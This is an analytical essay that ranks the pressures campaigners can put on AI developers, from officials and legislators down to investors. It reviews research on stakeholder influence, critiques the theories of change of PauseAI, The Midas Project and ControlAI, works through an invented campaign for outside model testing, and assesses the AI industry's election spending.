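The evidence supports ranking officials who can block something the company needs first and liability for proven harm second. A plausible ranking made before comparing the cases would have continued with denial of an input such as permits or staff, customers with an easy substitute, investors, and reputation alone. The evidence changes that ranking in three ways. Permits belong with the officials who grant them, which leaves employees as a separate pressure. Legislators need their own category because their laws applied to many companies at once. Investors move to the bottom.

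The overall order below gives equal weight to the size of the concessions each pressure has won and to how well they last. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Overall order | Speed | Size of concession | Durability | Availability to a small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Officials who can block something the company needs | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2. Legislators | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3. Courts, where someone can show harm | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
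| 4. Employees | 1= | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5. Customers with an easy substitute | 1= | 5= | 5= | 2 |
| 6. Reputation alone | 4 | 5= | 5= | 1 |
| 7. Investors whom campaigners can recruit | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Investor pressure ranks last because the influential investors wanted growth. Pressure from a large investor who wanted a slower pace would rank near the top, but none of the seven campaigns found one.

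Employee pressure could well move down this ranking. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) collects 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers from newspaper reports and finds that they peaked in the late 2010s. Early protests, including one against a censored search engine for China, succeeded quickly. Successes have since become rarer, partly because the companies retaliate more and sign contracts that bar them from cancelling in response to staff pressure. Project Maven may therefore be an unreliable precedent. AI researchers probably have more influence than most of the workers Abdalla studied, because they are scarcer and rivals compete to hire them.

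Campaigners who need a quick response do best with pressure from customers and employees. OpenAI reworded its contract in three days, and copyright owners got a response from the company as quickly as the boycott did, but families waited 34 days for parental controls. Officials and legislators usually took months or years, so a campaign against an imminent release can't rely on a new law.

Pressure from legislators ranks first for winning lasting concessions, because companies can drop voluntary promises, as Google did with its weapons pledge. Laws can weaken too. A federal order in December 2025 threatened SB 53 by discouraging states from regulating AI, but the law remains in force. Ziosi (2026) credits it in *Trust but Verify* with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

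The order nearly reverses for a group with little money. Anyone can start a petition or a boycott, and a small shareholding can be enough to file a resolution. Lawsuits are the hardest option because they usually need an injured plaintiff and experienced lawyers. Small groups can't sue over a breach of SB 53, but an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue under it, so a campaign with contacts inside a company has an option that others lack.

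Officials are easier to reach than you might expect given their power. Not For Private Gain influenced the OpenAI agreements mainly by writing letters. But the attorneys general had a veto only because OpenAI wanted to restructure, and a small group cannot create an opportunity like that. Critics of the plan then also had to deal with subpoenas from OpenAI.

### Why competitive pressure has no rank

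Rivals affect the cost of conceding, C, more than the threat, so competitive pressure can make the same lever succeed or fail. In the earlier example, a campaign threatened an expected loss of $10 million, and delaying a model would cost $1 billion, of which $995 million was business that would go to rivals. Let m be the share of the rival market that accepts the same delay, and suppose the lost business falls in proportion. In millions of dollars, the cost becomes

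C = 5 + 995(1 − m)

The campaign wins only if C is below 10, which requires m to be above 99.5%. Signing up most of the industry is not enough, because the remaining companies could still take too much business. An expected loss of $2 billion, like the one estimated for OpenAI's restructuring, would be enough even if no rival joined. A strong pressure can therefore work on a single company, without the nearly complete agreement among competitors that a weak one needs.

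This explains why executives who resisted regulation now ask for it. OpenAI opposed California's proposed AI safety law in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked the state to expand SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November it called for common standards so that companies taking longer to test and secure their systems don't lose out to faster ones. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation", according to Ya Libnan.

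Legislation is the only pressure in this comparison that both raises the threat and lowers C, because it penalises a company for refusing and applies the same rule to its competitors. However, a company can ask for regulation and still oppose the particular bill that would impose it.

### The 2024 guess and research on older campaigns

The reader who commented on Johnston's announcement in 2024 put employees and regulators first, then investors, and the public last. The reader was right about regulators. Employees mattered too, but mainly for small or moderate requests. The reader overrated investors and did not mention courts. The public did little by itself, but it had much more influence over data centres, where it elects the officials who issue permits.

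Researchers have studied a slightly different question, which is how companies decide which outsiders to answer. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) proposed that managers pay attention to people and groups that have power (they can make the company do something), legitimacy (others see their claim as proper) or urgency (their claim needs attention soon). It predicted that a group with all three would get the most attention.

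Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, changed the theory in two ways. They measured a group's importance by what the company did, since managers may notice a group and still ignore it. They also argued that power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of group, request and company, so the same group can be powerful in one campaign and powerless in another. They tested this on more than 600 actions over environmental issues in the United States between 1971 and 2003.

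The Midas Project's experience fits their argument well. Cognition ignored the group, but OpenAI gave it a substantive answer once the group could cite a statute.

*What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (2014), a research brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, reports that companies have responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to requests on issues the public considers legitimate. The second finding fits the AI cases better. Almost all voters accept the need to protect children and keep electricity bills down, and campaigns for these causes moved legislators and companies faster than warnings about a future catastrophe did. The first finding fits the cage-free campaigns, which had far more money than The Midas Project. It fits OpenAI's restructuring less well, because the coalition of more than fifty organisations failed to win its central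 demand, while the smaller Not For Private Gain won much of what it wanted.

Later work supports ranking courts above protest. Eesley, Decelles and Lenox (2021), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, found that protests and boycotts were associated with greater media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors' perceptions of risk. Shareholder votes rank much lower here than that result would suggest, probably because founders control the votes at several AI companies and because making investors nervous is only a step towards a concession. The environmental campaigns in these studies seldom asked a company to give up a race with its rivals, so the research probably understates the effect of C.

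### Objections to ranking the levers

Seven cases are very few, and a pressure that works only half the time would still succeed in both of two cases one time in four. Campaigners also choose their targets, which is why Lenox and Eesley (2009) modelled the choice of target together with the company's response in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*.

Leaving out one case at a time tests how secure the ranking is. Officials would still come first if either OpenAI's restructuring or the data centre denials were left out, because the other case would keep them there. Courts would stay in the top three if either Character.AI or OpenAI's teen protections were left out. The ranking of customers depends entirely on the Pentagon case, and so would that of employees without the talks on slowing down. The top three and the bottom place are therefore fairly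 secure, but the order from fourth to sixth could easily change.

Several pressures usually arrived together, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. The deletions of ChatGPT may have had two causes. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* reports that they jumped on the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so some users may have been reacting to the war rather than the deal. It is also unclear which pressure led to the teen version of ChatGPT. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that the attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over subjects that included children, days after Florida sued the company. The teen version launched about two months later, so either litigation or the officials' investigation could have prompted it.

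The order of events can sometimes rule out a pressure as a cause, as it ruled out the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry as the cause of OpenAI's promise of parental controls. Where it can't, the pressure still may not have helped, because research suggests that pressures can interfere with one another. *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* (2026) examined 785 yearly observations of US companies, using shareholder proposals to measure how varied the demands on them were. Greater variety across issues cut the later adoption of substantive social or environmental measures by 7.5 percentage points, and greater variety across groups cut it by 7.7 points. The effect was smaller when the groups collaborated. This could help explain why the protests against Anthropic's listing, which made three incompatible demands, achieved so little.

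*Webs Of Influence*, which draws on 250 million events reported in the media across many countries, appears to conflict with this finding. It finds that an issue becomes more important to managers when different kinds of groups take it up, but that this depends on how those groups interact, which signals how much they agree. The two results are consistent if a varied coalition helps when it makes one demand and hurts when it makes several.

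Publicity seems to help a campaign reach someone with power, and to achieve little otherwise. A more serious objection to ranking reputation sixth is that it works largely through the other pressures. But if reputation mattered most, the most publicised campaigns should have won the most. A boycott with more than two million claimed participants won a better clause, while a much quieter negotiation with two state offices won control over safety decisions.

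Protest may have another indirect effect. Abdalla argues that a "radical flank", activists who use more extreme tactics than the rest of a movement, could make current movements more effective. The seven cases contain no good test of this.

Reputational pressure may also become stronger now that Anthropic's shares trade every day. Soule (2021), a Stanford scholar of protest, cites research on campaigns by several movements between 1962 and 1990 in which companies' share returns fell 1.03% below expectations. Anthropic was worth about $1.7 trillion after its debut, so the same fall would erase roughly $17.5 billion of its market value. The company would lose no cash, but managers who hold shares would notice.

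The last objection is that most of the evidence comes from the United States, much of it from California. Campaigners elsewhere may have fewer means of pressure. The British parliamentarians who wrote to Google, for example, had no statute to rely on. The best foreign evidence for the ranking comes from the European Union, where the AI Act made safety reports enforceable.

The part of the ranking most likely to hold elsewhere is that people who can withhold something a company needs do better than people who can only criticise it. Who those people are will vary by country. Courts would rank lower where families can't easily sue, and local officials would rank lower where the national government decides where data centres go. None of the seven cases involved campaigns against Chinese developers, so the ranking may not apply to them.

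## How to write a campaign strategy around these pressures

A theory of change sets out, step by step, how a group expects its actions to produce the result it wants. PauseAI, The Midas Project and ControlAI, which wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), have each published some form of one. All three explain the danger well and give volunteers plenty to do, but they are less clear about why a particular person would then force a company to change.

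### What the document must contain

A strategy document should contain eight things. If a group can't fill one in, it needs to do more research before it launches.

1. A named target. Johnston suggested a test for this when launching The Midas Project, which is to ask which institution could end the campaign by meeting its demands.
2. An ask that outsiders can verify. Nobody can check whether a company "takes testing seriously", but anyone can check whether it published a tester's report on the day of a release.
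3. The lever and the person who controls it. "Regulators" is too vague. "The attorney general whose consent the company needs" is specific enough to plan around.
4. That person's reason to act, such as votes, legal risk or professional pride.
5. The company's cost of conceding, including the business it would lose to rivals.
6. The counter-moves the company and its allies will probably make.
7. A date for reviewing the plan.
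8. The results that would end the campaign, whether it has won or failed.

Campaigners may find the last item the hardest to write because it means planning for defeat, but it is also useful if they win. Johnston thinks public campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops went much further than was good for society. A company that can't see how a campaign would end also has little reason to concede, which was one of the weaknesses of the QuitGPT boycott.

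### PauseAI

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* starts from competitive pressure. Companies and countries gain so much from having the most powerful AI that PauseAI expects none of them to pause alone. It therefore wants a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control.

PauseAI sees two ways to achieve a pause. A few governments could start negotiating a treaty, probably at a summit, and others could join later, as happened with the bans on blinding laser weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. Or a company that the whole industry depends on could stop supplying it. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses.

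The treaty depends on politicians, and PauseAI says public awareness, public support and a feeling of responsibility should move them to act. But it also admits that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow down, because their countries gain economically and strategically from AI. The plan needs to address this, for example by listing governments that have little chance of leading in AI and could gain from restraining countries with a better chance.

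The supply-chain route would remove the competitive pressure between developers, since all of them would lose their chips together, but one supplier would bear nearly the whole cost. PauseAI proposes lobbying the suppliers and the governments with power over them, but it neither estimates that cost nor explains why the supplier would accept it. The three suppliers are also less alike than PauseAI suggests. Google trains models on chips it designs itself, so a halt at Nvidia would not stop Google, and a halt at ASML would leave TSMC's existing machines running.

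The rest of the document describes recruiting, protesting, emailing politicians and informing the public, but it gives no date for a review and no result that would make PauseAI change course. It does explain that protests are meant to attract attention and new members. By that standard, the mock trial of Google DeepMind in 2025 could succeed even if Google ignored it. A march in London in February 2026 did well by the same standard. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and about 300 people took part, in roughly equal numbers from each group.

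### The Midas Project

The Midas Project's 2024 plan did better on the first two items. It named Cognition and asked it to publish a policy on testing, so anyone could check whether it had done so. The plan relied on public opinion, as the cage-free campaigns did. But the customers for Cognition's product, Devin, were mostly businesses, and the plan did not name any of them or explain why they would complain.

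Johnston also wrote that the group did not plan to let up until it had won, which doesn't allow for losing. The Midas Project's fundraising page later that year came closer to a stopping rule, since it mentioned closing or changing direction if the group had no clear impact, but only "at a certain point". The group had about $50,000, enough for roughly a year, so in practice its funding determined when it would review its strategy. Johnston said that closing might be better than staying that small indefinitely.

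The group has since become more of a watchdog than a campaigner. In a November 2025 interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, Johnston discussed applying animal-rights groups' watchdog tactics to AI companies. On its current donation page, The Midas Project lists its work as monitoring, countering corporate propaganda and raising awareness, and promises to refuse money from the companies it monitors and their leaders. It doesn't name a means of pressure there, although SB 53 has given it one through California's attorney general.

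Johnston had noticed the same gap in other people's plans when grading the companies' safety frameworks in February 2025. Many supporters of these frameworks hoped companies would compete on safety to attract staff and public trust, but Johnston saw little urgency or rigour. Others hoped companies would use the frameworks to test practices that a law could later require. Seven months later California passed a law of roughly that kind, so the second hope has been better supported by events so far.

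### ControlAI

Of the three, ControlAI has the clearest way of applying pressure. Its *How to Help* sets out a plan with two steps: design policies against superintelligence, then convince policymakers in the most important countries to adopt them. Its staff brief legislators one at a time and ask each to take a public position. ControlAI calls this approach the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). Its *Designing the DIP* says a good plan should deal with the whole problem, be open about its aims, make good use of extra resources and strengthen democratic institutions. These criteria are sensible, but a plan could meet all four and still target people who can't deliver what the campaign wants.

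A 2026 assessment by lgonza and a co-author tried to measure how well the briefings work. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of its staff, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They report that about three staff members, starting with no contacts in December 2024, had collected 125 signatures from UK parliamentarians by May 2026. The signatories agreed that superintelligence threatens national security and that the most powerful systems need binding regulation. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not support the cause before a meeting signed.

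The assessment compares this with eight other British campaigns and ranks ControlAI at or near the top for speed. ControlAI does less well if only MPs are counted. Of its 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and about half of those were MPs, which comes to roughly 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. According to the assessment, the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and 61% public support before it began. That is a fair defence of ControlAI's staff, who were raising an issue few politicians had heard of, but they still signed up MPs more slowly.

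Signatures are also only an early step towards a law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign collected 412 MPs' signatures for a climate law, which Parliament passed three and a half years after the campaign launched. In Britain the government largely controls which bills get enough parliamentary time, so ministers have more power over whether a bill becomes law than individual MPs do. The assessment counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

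In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law and often serve to put pressure on the government.

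By that lower standard, the campaign may have achieved something. The letter also asked for an international agreement, and in November Burnham called for a global pact on human control of AI. But the pact would not be a ban, and Burnham had other reasons to act, including the Hugging Face attack.

| Group | Ask | Lever it states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty halting frontier development | Politicians, or a chip supplier | Why a government or supplier would accept the cost |
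| The Midas Project, 2024 | A published testing policy from Cognition | Public opinion | A customer or official who could make Cognition act |
| ControlAI | Laws banning superintelligence | Individual legislators | In Britain, a way to win over ministers |

### A worked plan for outside testing

Suppose a mid-sized developer earns $450 million a year, just below the threshold for SB 53's heavier duties, and sells its models mainly to hospitals and public agencies. All figures in this example are invented.

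The campaign asks the developer to give an independent tester four weeks with each major model before release and to publish the tester's report on release day. Outsiders can check the report's date and ask the tester whether it had the full four weeks.

The company releases two models a year. Each test costs it $0.5 million in fees and staff time. Each four-week delay costs another $2.5 million in profit, of which $2 million goes to rivals. The yearly cost of conceding, in millions of dollars, is

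C = 2 × (0.5 + 2.5) = 6

The campaigners have two candidate levers. Four hospital chains each bring the developer $7.5 million a year in profit, and their contracts come up for renewal in ten months. Each chain's head of purchasing could require outside tests in the next contract, and has a reason to, because patients might sue the hospital over a model that nobody independent had checked. The campaigners put the chance that a chain adopts the clause at 50%, and the chance that a chain with the clause would leave if the developer refused at another 50%. The developer's expected loss is

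4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.5 = 7.5

The developer is also bidding for a state contract that would bring in $40 million a year in profit. The state's chief information officer could make outside testing a condition of the contract, but has never set a similar condition and would expect losing bidders to challenge it. The campaigners think there is a 10% chance that the developer would lose the contract this way, so the expected loss is $4 million a year.

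The campaign should begin with the hospitals, because their threat exceeds C and the state's does not. Officials came first in the ranking of levers, but this official has little reason to act. The ranking helps identify which levers to investigate, but the numbers for a particular company can reverse it.

The hospitals' advantage is small. If a chain with the clause has only a 35% chance of leaving, the expected loss falls to $5.25 million and the developer should refuse. The campaigners should therefore talk to the purchasing departments before they announce anything. They can also reduce the cost of their demand. With two weeks of testing instead of four, C drops to $3.5 million, and the state contract alone would be enough. If the developer's rivals accept the same four weeks, C drops to $2 million.

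| Month | Step | What should have happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Send the developer a draft policy privately; interview the four chains' buyers | A meeting with someone who can approve the tests |
| 3 | Show the developer the planned public campaign and offer one more meeting | An agreement, or a clear refusal |
| 4–9 | Help doctors and buyers at the chains to propose the clause; publicise each chain that adopts it | At least one adoption |
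| 10 | Contracts come up for renewal | A signed testing policy |
| 12 | Review the campaign | A published report, or a decision to stop |

The campaigners can use the same figures to write the stopping rule in advance. Each chain that adopts the clause adds $3.75 million (0.5 × $7.5 million) to the developer's expected loss. The campaigners then decide what to do next based on how many chains have adopted it by the end of month 9.

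| Chains with the clause | Expected loss, $ million | Chance, if the 50% estimate is right | What the campaign does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6% | Stops, or starts again with another lever |
| One | 3.75 | 25% | Accepts two weeks of testing |
| Two or more | 7.5 to 15 | 69% | Holds out for four weeks |

If all four chains decline, the 50% estimate was probably wrong, and spending another year on the same hospitals would be a mistake. The chances are calculated as if each chain decides separately. If the chains copy one another, it becomes more likely that none or all four will agree. A group with enough staff could also work on the state contract. Together with one hospital chain, that contract would bring the expected loss to $7.75 million, enough for the full ask.

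The campaign also ends if it wins. When the first report appears on time, the campaigners should publicly praise the company and promise not to campaign against it over testing for a fixed period, perhaps 18 months. They should reopen the campaign early only if the company misses a report.

Campaigners must also expect the developer to offer something that looks like outside testing, such as a report from a consultancy it chose and paid. The clause could prevent this by letting the hospitals pick the tester. Opponents may then attack the tester. After Amodei proposed bringing evaluators from METR into AI companies, Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) argued that METR's personal and financial ties to Anthropic's circle made it a poor watchdog. METR denied this. The article is openly partisan, but a hospital buyer could reasonably ask about such ties,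 so the campaigners should publish the tester's funding and their own before anyone else does. They should also set aside money for lawyers, since OpenAI subpoenaed its critics.

### Does attacking partial progress backfire?

The promise to praise the developer assumes that companies learn from how campaigners treat them. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston warned that advertisements quoting AI executives could silence them. ControlAI ran the advertisements to attack the companies' safety policies as inadequate. Johnston compared the likely result to specification gaming, in which an AI system follows its instructions literally but misses their purpose. A company under this kind of pressure may try harder to improve its image without improving its conduct.

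The argument fits the decision rule. Let a be the damage campaigners do to a company that publishes an imperfect safety policy, and b the damage they do to one that publishes nothing. Publishing pays only if

b − a > C

If the company with a policy attracts more criticism than the silent one, b − a is negative, and even a policy that costs nothing to write is a bad choice for the company. Advertisements that use executives' warnings also direct public anger at the executives who speak frankly rather than those who keep quiet.

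Readers replied that the public deserves to know if the people building AI think it might kill everyone, whatever effect this has on the executives. One pointed out that ControlAI thought the companies were already behaving badly by building larger models, so it saw no cooperation to reward. Another thought executives would never stop talking, because others would take over the debate if they did. This reader wanted different groups to increase both praise and attacks at the same time, and cited signs of a radical flank effect in the climate and animal movements.

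Johnston accepted that extreme action might make modest reforms more acceptable, but doubted that attacking a modest reform makes it more likely. Johnston's example was animal activists, such as PETA, who call cage-free eggs a scam. In Johnston's experience as a campaigner, this only spread the belief that the reform was meaningless, although the evidence showed that it nearly halved the hours hens spend suffering. The reader who had wanted more attacks withdrew the objection.

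Research on the radical flank supports part of each side's case. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments in which people read about moderate and radical groups in the animal-rights and climate movements. Support for the moderate group rose when the radical group used extreme tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable, but not when the radical group made extreme demands. A British study by Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted a motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

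These results give PauseAI and ControlAI little reason to expect a flank effect of their own, since both make radical demands by ordinary means such as marches and briefings. StopAI, whose members have blocked doorways, is closer to what the experiments tested. But both studies measured public sympathy for a moderate group, which is at best an indirect influence on a company's decisions. Neither tested what happens if radicals attack a concession that moderates have just won.

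Radical demands can still persuade people directly. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Representative Greg Casar came to fear human extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping AI development. In September 2026, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill had support from employees of AI companies but was unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

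Campaigners continued to attack partial steps in 2026. In August, dozens of companies warned that AI would make cyberattacks far more widespread, and Public Citizen called the warning hypocritical (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*). After Amodei and other chief executives called for a slower pace, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction (Miotti, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). Public Citizen told the companies they could answer its criticism by accepting binding rules and independent oversight, whereas Miotti gave them no credit for moving.

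The companies have not visibly responded as Johnston feared. Amodei published a second essay in November, and Anthropic delayed its next model. But nobody can count the warnings that executives decided not to give. thezvi also reports that AI companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction, mainly through office culture. Campaigners can't tell how much of that comes from fear of being quoted in advertisements.

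So far the fear of silence looks exaggerated for chief executives, and Johnston's narrower point looks right. A group that thinks a concession is too small can demand more without publicly calling it worthless. If several groups are working on one company, the strategy should specify which of them will praise it.

### Leading the Future

Campaigners who rely on legislators should also expect the industry to spend money on elections. The largest effort so far is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted light federal rules that would override state AI laws.

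The first AI super PAC was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, writes that Fairshake spent $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown and probably made other candidates afraid to propose rules for crypto. Piper argues that this tactic works for issues most voters ignore, and that AI is no longer one of them.

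Leading the Future's main example was Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First, a rival network whose donors include Amodei, spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. The table's totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

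| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| On the Bores primary | $8 million against | $15 million in support |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. If each of its 48 candidates had a 90% chance of winning without its spending, about 43 would be expected to win. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted crypto and AI money together and found that the side those super PACs backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called.

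Leading the Future spent the most in the general election, more than $4 million, on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Candidates it backed also lost House races in North Carolina and Montana.

The losses are weak evidence that AI money hurts a candidate. Democrats did very well across the country, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost without the AI money. But both networks seem to have thought the money was a risk. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank shortly before the vote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Voters had turned against the industry by then. In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two thirds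 of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote major state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Leading the Future's money didn't reliably buy loyalty either. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

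Campaigners responded in several ways that a plan could copy. In April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other groups named the super PAC's donors and asked five Democrats in Congress to reject its endorsement. One of the five, Jimmy Gomez of California, later lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, had spent money opposing Gomez and $300,000 supporting Gonzalez-Torres. The spending may have mattered less than local issues, but it showed other members of Congress that an industry endorsement also carries a risk.

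OpenAI's staff had a larger effect on the campaign money. Many of them objected to Brockman's donations after the Bores race, and he dropped a planned $25 million gift, according to NDTV Profit. That gift could have paid for three more campaigns the size of the one against Bores, so the employees weakened the industry's threat to legislators without asking OpenAI to change a model.

Campaigners can also reduce the risk to each legislator by recruiting many sponsors for a bill. With the $34 million it had left, Leading the Future could afford about four campaigns like the one against Bores. If a bill has k sponsors who are equally likely targets, the chance that any one of them faces such a campaign is

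4 ÷ k

If a bill has five sponsors, each faces an 80% risk. With 40 sponsors the risk falls to 10%, which a legislator might accept for a popular cause. The lead author will still face more than an equal share of the risk, as Bores did, so campaigners should ask someone with a safe seat to take that role.

Industry money has a better chance of blocking a federal law than of choosing who sits in Congress. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A bill also needs the House and the president's signature, and the industry can block it by winning at any one of these stages. A plan that depends on a federal law should therefore also include a target that can act without one, such as a state attorney general or a group of large customers. Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028, so campaigners who want a vote before then should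 schedule their review for the end of 2027, before the primaries begin.
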